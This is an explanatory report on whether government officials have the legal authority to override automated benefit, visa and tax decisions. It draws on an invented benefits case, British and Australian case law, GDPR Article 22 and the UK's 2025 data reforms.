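# Unclear legal authority as a barrier to human override of automated government decisions

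## What overriding an automated government decision involves

Government agencies in many countries use software to grant, refuse, rank and cancel benefits, visas and services. They usually say that an official can step in when a result looks wrong. An override replaces the software's result in a particular case with a different one, and someone must have the legal power to make it. That power is often hard to find, because the statute may not mention software, and the regulations, the staff manual and the program may conflict. One explanation for why wrong results go uncorrected is that officials do not know whether the law lets them change the results.

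In an invented case, Petra, an officer at a benefits agency, handles claims for a rent supplement. One claimant is a hospital porter whose wages barely change from month to month, but in March his employer paid him eight months of back pay at once. The agency's software averages his earnings over three months, places him above the income limit and returns a refusal. Petra has his payslips and thinks the refusal is wrong.

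If the refusal goes out whatever she thinks, it is an automated decision, meaning that software determines the outcome for a person, using either written rules or a model that has learned from past cases. If the software gives her a score or a recommendation and she formally decides, it is decision support. Agencies and their critics sometimes disagree about which of the two a system provides. The British benefits department has stressed that it automates processing steps, not decisions. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records this position but found that the automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in the decisions themselves. Social Security Scotland openly lets software decide, though only in the claimant's favour. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, it awards the Scottish Child Payment automatically when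 a claim meets the criteria and hands over all other claims, so software alone could not have refused the porter under that design.

Authority to override is the legal power to substitute a different outcome, and a button marked "change result" does not prove that an official has it. Australia's aged care assessment tool was designed with override buttons, HelloCare (2025) reported, but by November 2025 new staff directives had reversed the earlier permission to adjust its results. Petra has discretion if the law lets her choose between outcomes. If she has that choice but treats a manual or tool as binding, she is unlawfully fettering her discretion. Deference is following the software's outcome despite having grounds to doubt it, as Petra would if she let the refusal stand in spite of the payslips. The override rate is the share of cases in which she and her colleagues replace the software's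 outcome. Under European and British rules on automated decisions, a decision counts as solely automated unless it had meaningful human involvement.

### How a rule reaches the official

Four layers of rules shape the decision on Petra's screen. Under the Act, the agency "may" pay a supplement to anyone in need of help with rent. The minister's regulations define need by average earnings over three months, excluding exceptional payments. The agency's manual requires staff to accept the software's result. The software averages everything on the payroll record, including back pay, and only team leaders can use its "change result" field.

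Each of these layers conflicts with every other on at least one point. The Act leaves a choice where the regulations set a formula. The regulations exclude back pay, but the software counts it and the manual lets nobody apply the exclusion. The software shows team leaders a field that the manual forbids them to use. Both the manual and the software remove the choice that the Act gave.

In law, regulations are valid only within the limits of the Act, and a manual cannot narrow a choice that the Act gives an official. According to *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report to the New South Wales parliament by the NSW Ombudsman, the state's complaints watchdog, courts accept guidance about discretion only if it leaves the range of choice intact and officials remain free to depart from it in individual cases. The Ombudsman suggests that software that walks an official through a decision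 tree might be a new form of such guidance.

But officials meet the layers in the opposite order. Petra looks at the screen all day, opens the manual when she doesn't understand something on it, and may never have read the Act. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) similarly argues that when officials in United States federal agencies have to work through a digital system, its design can matter as much as the wording of the rule behind it.

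Some of the disagreement arises because statutory language is hard to translate exactly into code. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) gives the example of a Belgian rule that lets migrants in the country apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislature deliberately left the phrase open to cover unforeseen events. A programmer automating the rule would have to list the circumstances in advance, and that list would replace the open-ended phrase. Smuha's real cases illustrate the problem less neatly. Under a plan launched in 2006 to automate eligibility checks for welfare programmes, Indiana's system treated any slip in the application process, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, which led directly to a denial. Idaho used a statistical model to set care budgets for disabled adults. An entry for "other neurological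 impairment(s)" lowered a budget by $8,095, although greater need should have raised it.

In other cases, the law changes but the code is not updated. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian job seekers lost payments through automatic cancellations without the oversight that the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the agencies had not made sure their systems complied with an amended statute.

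### Four acts that pass for human review

Agencies use the phrase "human review" for several acts that rest on quite different legal powers.

| Act | In Petra's case | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override | She grants the supplement although the software returned a refusal | Power to make the decision and, where the output already counts as the agency's decision, power to substitute another |
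| Input correction | She takes the back pay out of the earnings field and runs the calculation again | Power to find and record the facts |
| Escalation | She refers the claim to someone who may change the result | None over the outcome for Petra; power to change it for the person who receives the referral |
| Review after a complaint | The porter appeals | Power under the legislation on appeals or complaints |

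Override requires the most legal authority. The NSW Ombudsman explains that Parliament gives a statutory power to a person or a legal body, who can commonly delegate it to other people but never to a machine. Petra therefore needs a delegation that covers rent supplements. If she has one and the software only recommends, she needs nothing further, because the decision is hers. The delegation may not be enough if the statute treats the computer's output as the agency's decision. Some Australian federal statutes do this without giving anyone the power to substitute a different decision, which the Ombudsman thought could be problematic in practice.

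Correcting an input seems more modest than overriding a decision, but it can produce the same result. Australian privacy law requires something similar: agencies must take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate, up to date and complete, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies. But correction can fix only errors in the software's inputs. The porter did receive the back pay, and Petra may remove it from the earnings field only because the regulations exclude exceptional payments. Without that exclusion, she would be recording something false to get the result she preferred, which is a concealed override. Manipulating inputs can also work against the person concerned. An independent review of Aboriginal children in care in New South Wales, which the NSW Ombudsman cites, found that staff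 could manipulate the state's child protection assessment tool and produce a punitive approach to Aboriginal families.

Escalation does not necessarily solve the problem of authority. If Petra refers the case to a team leader who has the field on her screen but no delegated authority to use it, the team leader cannot lawfully change the result either.

Review that starts with a complaint misses everyone who accepts a wrong refusal. Reviewers' powers also vary. A tribunal that rehears the merits can usually substitute its own decision for the agency's, a court that checks legality will more often send the case back, and an ombudsman can generally only recommend. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, which followed a complaint by a man seeking protection visas for himself and his family, recommended that the immigration department review its safeguards. Its wider message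 was that agencies should be ready to check an automated output once a serious question about it arises. Even a tribunal is limited by the underlying statute. If fixed rules have replaced all discretion, the right to a rehearing may become "a meaningless and empty charade", a phrase the NSW Ombudsman quotes.

### What the law may provide

For any particular decision, the law may require individual judgement, permit override, forbid it, or leave the matter unclear.

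Where the law requires individual judgement, officials have to keep an open mind about departing from the software's output. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists the usual signs that a statute requires this judgement, including the word "may", a range of options, and broad standards such as "fit and proper person". Signing off at the end of the process is not enough. Australia's Federal Court has overturned immigration decisions because the decision-maker had the papers for too short a time to have read them. When the law requires individual judgement, an officer who defers to the output without considering a different decision is acting unlawfully.

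Other statutes expressly permit override, sometimes only under narrow conditions. Under section 495B of Australia's Migration Act, the minister may replace a computer's decision only after certifying that the program was not functioning correctly, and only with a decision more favourable to the person. A clause like that might not help Petra, because her software averaged the porter's earnings as its designers intended.

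The law can also forbid override. An official who substitutes a result then acts without power, and a court could set the new decision aside. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes a report in which Australia's federal ombudsman found that aged care assessors have no authority under current law to replace their tool's decisions. A ban on override differs from an absence of discretion. If the regulations fix a single correct answer for the porter, Petra has no discretion, but the software can still get that answer wrong, and someone may have the power to correct it.

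Law is unclear when competent lawyers who have read all the layers could defend either answer. An official's ignorance of clear law is a separate problem, and it can occur even where the law plainly prohibits an override, as in the aged care case. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, in Orange City Life, reports the ombudsman's complaint that the department itself did not understand key components of the legal framework it had created. Redrafting a statute does little for staff who have not been told what it already provides.

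### Where the doubt comes from

The simplest source of doubt is an Act that does not specify whether an official can depart from a computer's output, either because it predates the software or because it only authorises the agency to use a computer. The NSW Ombudsman knew of no Australian court ruling on the effect of such a bare authorisation. Four years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote that the courts had still not given definitive guidance on whether a decision-maker must exercise every discretion personally.

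Vague wording is harder to spot, because the text addresses the point but supports two readings. Australia's business names statute, for example, bars a name that is "nearly identical" to one already on the register, and the minister may make rules for determining what that means. A program applies the rules, and its output counts in law as the regulator's decision. The program accepted Central Coast Surf Academy although the register already held Central Coast Surf School. In six cases that the NSW Ombudsman collected, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal upheld results of this sort because it held that the coded rules alone settled the matter, even though tribunal members criticised the outcomes as arbitrary or counter-intuitive. In three others, one of them from October 2021, the tribunal gave "nearly identical" its ordinary meaning and set the registrations aside. An official at the regulator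 could not have told from these nine decisions whether she had to follow the program.

Petra's difficulty is a conflict between two layers, the Act and the manual. Such a conflict is often easier to resolve legally than it looks, because the Act outranks the manual, and a lawyer might settle the matter in an afternoon. But Petra does not have a lawyer, and the people who wrote the manual may also assess her work.

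### The claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that unclear legal authority makes officials afraid of acting unlawfully or taking the blame, so they defer to automated decisions and leave errors uncorrected.

Any step in this chain can fail. Officials may never notice the doubt about their authority, or may notice it and override anyway. If the software is right and the official's suspicion is mistaken, deference prevents an error. Officials can also fear blame when the law is clear. The NSW Ombudsman describes an administrator who is not certain that the machine's answer is right. Accepting the answer is unlikely to make the administrator personally responsible for a bad outcome, but overruling it carries a very high risk of blame. That account does not depend on doubt about legal authority. For the claim to hold, unclear law has to add to this fear, for example by leaving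 Petra with no provision to cite when a manager asks why she departed from the result.

Other explanations predict the same behaviour, and several may apply at once. Officials may trust the tool. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, describes automation bias as blind trust in automation and warns that officials who succumb to it may unlawfully fetter their discretion. On that account, the legal fault results from deference rather than causing it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, pair automation bias with "selective adherence", officials' tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes they already hold.

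Workload may also explain why officials don't override the software. Departing from its result typically takes an extra step, such as a written justification, and Smuha notes that targets for handling files quickly discourage officials from taking it. In other cases, the software may offer no way to override the result. Petra's "change result" field stays locked however clearly the Act is worded. The NSW Ombudsman observes that the technical staff who maintain such systems typically work apart from the administrators who use them, so even a conscientious official may struggle to find out how the system produced a result.

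An official may also follow an automated result because the statute clearly prohibits overriding it. In an agency's records, this can look exactly the same as following the result because the official is unsure whether the law allows an override. Clarifying the statute might free the unsure official to override, but Parliament would have to change the statute to remove a clear prohibition.

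## Whether an official may depart from the software when the statute is silent

Many statutes that give officials power over benefits, visas or taxes never mention software. Whether an official working under one of them may depart from a computer's result therefore depends on general administrative law, the principles that courts apply to every public power. Those principles settle more cases than one might expect when the statute is silent. But judges developed them in disputes about grants, schools and ministers' directions, and have rarely applied them to software. Tomlinson and Thomas, in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, call the British legal environment unpredictable largely for that reason.

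### Who holds the power

A British statute often gives a power to the Secretary of State, who cannot personally decide every claim. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, courts have accepted that officials may decide in the minister's place. The official acts as the minister's alter ego, and the decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that this is not delegation. Other statutes do let the named office-holder delegate the power to staff.

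Neither arrangement clearly extends to a computer. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns agencies not to assume that a minister's authority passes to an automated system as it passes to an official. A statutory power to delegate to people does not necessarily include machines either. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation has come to allow a great deal of delegation within government but still has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms.

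This uncertainty slightly helps Petra, the benefits officer in the invented case. If Parliament gave the power to the minister and she is the authorised official, the software has no power of its own that she needs permission to displace. Its recommendation has roughly the standing of a colleague's advice. Sales sees little difficulty about legal power when a human actively makes the decision and uses AI as an aid. He sees much more when no human takes part in individual cases. An agency must then first ask whether it may decide in this way at all. If it may not, the porter could challenge his refusal, but Petra would not gain a power to grant his claim merely because the software lacked a power to refuse it.

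By contrast, under a statute like Australia's business names legislation, the program's output already counts as the agency's decision, and an official needs a legal power to reopen it.

### "May" and "must"

Once it is clear who holds a power, the wording of the statute determines how much choice the holder has. A single Act can settle some matters and leave others open, as the Industrial Development Act 1966 did in the House of Lords case *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). Under the Act, the Board of Trade, whose role later passed to the minister, "may" make grants towards new machinery and plant, but most vehicles were excluded. British Oxygen wanted grants for its gas tankers, for hydrogen cylinders mounted on trailers, and for a very large number of loose cylinders. Lord Reid held that the tankers were vehicles and that the mounted cylinders were parts of vehicles,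 so the ministry had no choice about either.

The loose cylinders could qualify, at least in part. But qualifying did not entitle the company to the money, because the word "may" left the ministry free to decide whether to pay an eligible applicant.

Under the Australian tax provision at issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Commissioner of Taxation "may" waive interest on a debt. If the taxpayer paid late, however, the Commissioner "may only" do so in listed circumstances, such as when the delay was not the taxpayer's fault. The last listed circumstance is that a waiver is "otherwise appropriate", which restores most of the Commissioner's discretion. A programmer who coded only the specific circumstances would replace that broad discretion with a checklist.

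Petra's rules are similarly divided into a fixed part and a discretionary part. Deciding whether eight months of back pay is an exceptional payment under the regulations takes judgement, but it isn't legal discretion, because only one answer is lawful. The word "may" in the Act applies only after the porter qualifies. Petra disagrees with the software about the fixed part. If she is right about the back pay, granting the claim would follow the regulations, and the software has departed from them.

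### Why discretion implies freedom to depart

The rule against fettering applies to the part of a scheme that the statute leaves to discretion. In the House of Lords case, the ministry had decided not to pay grants on any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million over three years on cylinders costing about £20 each. It argued that a body with discretion could not bind itself in advance by such a rule.

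The company lost on that point. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority facing many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. He saw no objection, provided the authority was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, though it did not have to hold an oral hearing. The ministry's officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so they could keep their threshold.

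English courts still apply the principle. *Discretion restated*, a note by the law firm Capsticks, describes a Court of Appeal judgment that a decision-maker may have a policy but must at least be willing to consider whatever an applicant wishes to say. The High Court had found unlawful fettering but refused a remedy, on the ground that the applicant would very probably have got the same result anyway. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal.

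The argument extends to software because a program applies a policy to every case it receives. If the people who hold the discretion must accept its output, they cannot act on anything new that a claimant tells them unless the program has a field for it. A decision-maker with discretion must therefore be free to reject the tool's result. Sales reaches a similar position. He expects some people to present relevant factors that an algorithm was not trained on, and says the human decision-maker must not refuse to consider them. In his view, using an automated system could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight, has considered all the relevant data, and has the authority and competence to change the decision. If so, authority to override helps make use of the tool lawful, and an agency that gives no one this authority puts its decisions at risk.

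A junior official can rely on this reasoning only to a limited extent. Lord Reid placed the duty to listen on the ministry as a whole, and nothing in his speech suggests that every clerk had to be able to approve a grant for a cylinder. An agency could probably comply by binding its front-line staff to the software and sending unusual cases to a senior officer with the power to change the result. But the manual at Petra's agency binds the team leaders too, so nobody can listen. A court could find that the agency had fettered its discretion, but that would not mean Petra herself had the authority to grant the claim when she first saw it.

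### When departing is the unlawful act

Where the law fixes the criteria, an official runs the opposite risk of making an exception she has no power to make. Suppose the regulations counted all earnings, with no exclusion for exceptional payments. The porter's average would then be over the limit, and Petra would have to refuse him, even though his usual wages were modest and his back pay came at an odd time. The rule against fettering would not help her, because it protects discretion that the law has given, and here she would have none. Paying him anyway would be as unlawful as ignoring a discretion she did have.

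An official's duty is to apply the criteria, and the program is a tool for doing that. If the criteria are fixed, she may not depart from them, but she may well have to depart from the software, unless a statute gives its output legal force of its own. She has a sound reason to reject a result if the program has misapplied the regulation, but not if she only finds the regulation harsh.

Officials often cannot tell whether the software has applied the law correctly. A result that looks like a coding error may reflect an amendment the official has never read, and one that looks like settled law may come from a programmer's shortcut. It is unlawful to follow the software without thought when the law gives the official a choice, or to depart from it when the criteria are fixed and the software has applied them correctly. An official who does not know which kind of scheme she is working under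 therefore cannot be sure that either course is lawful, even if following the software is safer for her career.

### The duty to inquire, and whether it covers the tool

An official cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from a tool until someone knows how reliable it is. The nearest existing duty to find this out comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council had abandoned a plan to replace its selective grammar schools. The Secretary of State directed it to carry out the plan because he thought the council had too little time to select pupils for the coming year, particularly since teachers were threatening not to cooperate.

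As Huq (2026) recounts in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

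Huq argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry should apply to AI advice. Where a recommendation materially influences a decision, the inquiry would cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. He is referring to what Butler calls augmented decision-making, in which a system makes a recommendation or initial classification and a person reviews it and acts. The public authority remains legally responsible for these decisions, although the special safeguards in British data protection law for solely automated decisions do not apply to them. The reliability of a machine-learning tool depends on its training data, design and testing, which an official cannot see from a score.

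Huq and Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, disagree about how strictly courts should enforce the duty to inquire. At present the authority mainly decides what to look into, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it, and that it is not enough for further inquiries to have been sensible or desirable. Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where the technology threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more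 central the tool's reliability becomes and the harder it is to call ignorance of it rational.

Huq's reply works well against an agency that has never tested its tool. It seems weaker against one that ran a small trial, got tolerable results and stopped there. To rule against that agency, a judge would have to find that no reasonable agency could have been content with the trial, and many mediocre trials would meet that standard. Craig's approach would let judges reject more of them, but it would also draw judges further into technical questions they are poorly placed to answer.

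The argument would apply to two of the Home Office's asylum tools. One summarises applicants' interviews and the other searches information about their countries of origin. In the pilots, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, and 5% of users were not confident in the accuracy of the search tool. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, concludes that the Home Office is under a heightened *Tameside* duty and that, before relying on the tools, it should measure how often they are wrong, assess their effect on the quality of decisions, test for bias, and consider whether something else would achieve the same efficiency. It should then keep monitoring them. Sales suggests more cautiously that courts could use a duty of this type to make authorities examine the risk of bias in the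 systems they choose.

The Open Rights Group opinion does not pursue the argument that the software unlawfully fetters caseworkers' discretion, because caseworkers still appear to make the decisions themselves. Its concern is that a caseworker will read the summary, skip the transcript, and so might miss a fact that the law requires her to consider. The opinion argues that the software having "considered" that fact would not meet the requirement. The Home Office maintains that decision-makers must still review the full transcript, but the opinion found no clear published guidance saying so, and the summaries contain no cross-references to help a caseworker check them. The opinion argues a case for a campaign group and relies only on public information, and no court has yet ruled on it.

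Even the strictest version of the duty would only require the agency to find out whether its tool works, and would not give anyone authority to override it. If testing showed that Petra's software mishandles back pay, the agency could hardly keep relying on it for claims like the porter's, but her power to replace a result would still depend on her delegation. She could, however, cite a published error rate for back-pay cases as evidence if a manager asked why she disagreed with the software.

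### *Pintarich* and the decision that nobody made

This reasoning depends on being able to tell when a decision has been made. An Australian tax dispute showed how uncertain that can be when software produces the letters. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to both men and noted that the tax itself should be paid in full while the office considered the interest.

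Celantano then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he had not read. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano later testified that the letter should not have mentioned interest. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* adds that the system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office kept considering his request, refused it in May 2015, and a year later waived only a very small part of the interest.

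Pintarich argued that the letter had already granted the waiver. Both sides accepted that, if it had, the office had used up its power to decide. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the trial judge held that the letter did not purport to communicate a decision on the interest and that nobody had gone through the deliberation needed to make one. On appeal, all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich did, as an offer to settle the whole debt. He still lost two to one, because Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and Celantano had never reached the conclusion expressed in the letter.

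The majority took this test from an earlier case in which a refugee tribunal had signed its decision but not yet sent it. No one doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his conclusion became final. Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that the test fairly described how people usually make decisions but thought it a poor guide to the different problem in this case. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by citing what its officer privately had in mind. He added that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", as departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions.

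The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but considered the facts quite unusual and unlikely to arise very often. Kerr doubted that such cases would be rare, given how closely human and automated decision-making were becoming entwined. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

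Under the majority's test, a refusal issued by a program may not be a decision in law if no human has reached any conclusion. An official would then have nothing to override and could simply make the first decision herself, so long as she holds the power. On Kerr's approach, a refusal that the agency sends out in the ordinary course would normally count as a decision, and she would need some basis for reopening it. One basis Kerr mentioned is that Australian courts sometimes allow a decision-maker to treat a decision as void and make it again if the original contained a sufficiently serious legal error. The tax office had chosen not to argue this. Petra might be able to rely on it, because her software ignores an exclusion in the regulations.

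The majority's test could harm claimants even where it helps officials. A favourable letter might turn out to be worthless, as Pintarich's did, and a person refused by a machine might have no "decision" to challenge in court. *Deliberation and automation*, an article that uses the case to examine Australia's federal judicial review statute, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision", partly for this reason. The majority did not settle whether a court could review such a refusal, since it found the cases on what courts can review of little help with the question before it. It also accepted that its test might not suit every issue. The case concerned a form letter that misstated an officer's intentions, not a program designed to decide or a statute under which the output counts as a decision.

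British law is no more settled. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, treats whether an administrative decision requires human thought as one of the ambiguities that automation has amplified. *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, a London School of Economics thesis, finds that some existing doctrines adapt well to automation while others clash with it.

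### Whether officials should be free to depart

Where the law can be read either way, it matters whether binding officials to the software's result would be good. The main argument for binding them is equal treatment. Two claimants with the same payslips should get the same answer whichever officer handles the file. Sales points out that where officials make very large numbers of decisions, as in immigration and welfare, no official could check her reasoning against every earlier case, whereas a system can apply one rule throughout and is free of personal whim, unless its programming or data introduces bias. Consistency also lets people predict what they will receive. British courts have given consistency some legal weight. In certain circumstances an applicant has a right to a decision under the agency's own policy, although equal treatment is not a free-standing principle of administrative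 law.

The need to control public spending is another reason for officials not to depart from the software. At the standard grant rate of 20%, waiving the £25 threshold for British Oxygen's cylinders could have cost more than £800,000, and other buyers of cheap equipment would have asked for the same. Departures may also make decisions less accurate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes accumulating evidence that, over many cases, AI tools often make fewer mistakes in either direction than most human decision-makers. And officials who are free to depart may do so unevenly, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's work on selective adherence suggests.

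These arguments are serious, but the value of equal treatment depends on which distinctions the software can draw. A program that averages back pay treats the porter like a colleague whose wages really are higher, and it repeats the mistake for every claimant with back pay, whereas an erratic officer affects only her own caseload. The accuracy argument also relies on averages. A tool can be more accurate than officials overall and still be wrong in the few cases where the official has a payslip that the tool has misread. The useful comparison is between the tool alone and the tool combined with the overrides that officials actually make. Aggregate error rates for machines and humans working separately do not provide that comparison. The Regulatory Review itself makes exceptions for unique circumstances and fundamental value choices.

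The argument for individual judgement begins with those exceptions. Drafters and programmers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and Sales thinks AI is not currently well suited to applying some legal standards, such as whether a person is of good character. He wants humans to remain as "safety-valves", particularly in welfare and social housing, where people's livelihoods depend on the decision. He also values people being heard by another human, although this helps them little if the official has no power to act.

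Individual judgement improves decisions only if officials spot unusual cases more often than they mistake ordinary cases for unusual ones. A sympathetic hearing may also favour claimants who explain themselves well over others with the same facts. And if Parliament has deliberately fixed a criterion, a hard case is a reason to amend it, because an official who softens it for individual claimants is making policy without being elected to do so.

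On balance, the arguments for consistency justify making departures harder, for example by requiring written reasons or reserving the power to senior staff. They do not justify forbidding departures where the statute gives a choice, because the legislature has already decided that cases may differ. They are an even weaker reason to keep a result that misapplies fixed criteria. If Petra is right that the back pay should not count, equal treatment requires the agency to find everyone else whose back pay the software averaged and correct their claims too.

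## What European and British law on automated decisions says about override

Data protection law and the European Union's AI Act both cover automated decisions, but they place duties on organisations rather than giving officials the power to override the software. Both call for human involvement, and the word "authority" appears in the AI Act and in regulators' guidance on data protection. An agency may therefore be required to have someone with authority oversee the software, even where the law on benefits, visas or tax gives that person no power to change the result.

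### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects, such as refusing someone a benefit, or that affect a person in a similarly significant way. European regulators' guidelines reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let an agency avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm". According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, the guidelines call for more than token involvement, by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

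An official's authority to change a decision is therefore part of the test for whether Article 22 applies, but the article does not grant that authority. If Petra has no power to change the refusal of the porter's claim, the refusal is solely automated even if she signs it. Her agency must then qualify for one of the article's exceptions or stop deciding claims this way.

Courts also look at how staff work with automated systems. Shoosmiths describes a recent Austrian ruling in which several practices counted against treating a system's results as solely automated decisions. Staff were trained to make their own assessments, routinely checked results, kept records, and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, who could also ask for an independent review. An agency could adopt all of these practices, most of which are good administration, and still leave its staff unsure which employees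 may lawfully substitute a different result.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where the person explicitly consents, or where EU or national law authorises them. Government agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law, which carries the weakest guarantee of human intervention. If a decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) expressly gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. If it rests on national law, the article requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to protect the person. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention as one such measure but is not binding. A claimant's chance of reaching an official who can change the result therefore depends on national statutes, and countries such as Germany and Finland have written their own.

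While Britain still had Article 22, it filled the gap with section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Someone whose claim had been refused by a computer could ask the agency to reconsider, or to take a new decision that was not based solely on automated processing. This is among the closest that data protection law has come to describing an override, but the agency had to take the new decision under the same benefit rules as the old one.

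### When following a score counts as an automated decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

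The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would owe them nothing under Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

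The test depends on how decision-makers use a score in practice, even if they are free to depart from it. No rule stopped the banks from lending to people with low scores. An agency therefore cannot rely on its officials' formal power to override if they almost never use it. Refusing nearly everyone with a low score counts as relying on it "strongly", and an office that departs from one recommendation in three presumably does not. Many offices will fall somewhere between, and it is unclear how the test applies to them. The ruling refers to contracts, but its reasoning about the gap in protection would apply equally well to a tax office that scores claimants for a benefits agency.

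People can demand human intervention from the organisation responsible for the automated decision, which under the ruling may be the one that produced the score. A reviewer at SCHUFA could correct a score but not grant a loan, and a reviewer at the tax office in that example could not award a rent supplement. Shoosmiths concludes that organisations using other people's tools must accept responsibility for compliance and be ready to share it under a written agreement. Such an agreement could settle which of two public bodies hears the complaint, but it could not give either body a statutory power it lacks.

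### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have reworded Article 22. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings national regulators together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, asked for the changes to be clarified (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

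National governments moved in the same direction. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but would ease the exception for contracts, because a company could call an automated decision necessary even if a human could have taken it. That would matter far more to lenders than to benefits agencies. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position, so the October agreement left Article 22 in force unchanged. The debate has been much more about when organisations may automate decisions than about what a human reviewer may then change.

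### British law since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR after leaving the EU, but has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A public agency may now let software alone make significant decisions as part of its public tasks. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, including many decisions about disability benefits.

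The old ban did not apply to decisions that involved a human, which gave agencies a reason to include one in each decision. Shoosmiths points out that this reason has largely gone and that a human need not be involved until somebody complains. The government's AI Playbook, a voluntary guide for civil servants last updated in February 2025, still tells services that affect people's legal rights to leave the decision to a human. Civil servants who follow the Playbook will be more cautious than the Act now requires.

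Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not mention authority, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, does in draft guidance published in March. According to that guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should have "discretion and authority to alter the decision" and be able to influence the outcome. They should also understand how the system works and where it fails, take the relevant data into account, and review the decision while there is still time to change it. They should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

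Entering data does not count as meaningful involvement either. If Petra deletes the back pay from the earnings field and the software then grants the supplement, the decision is still solely automated.

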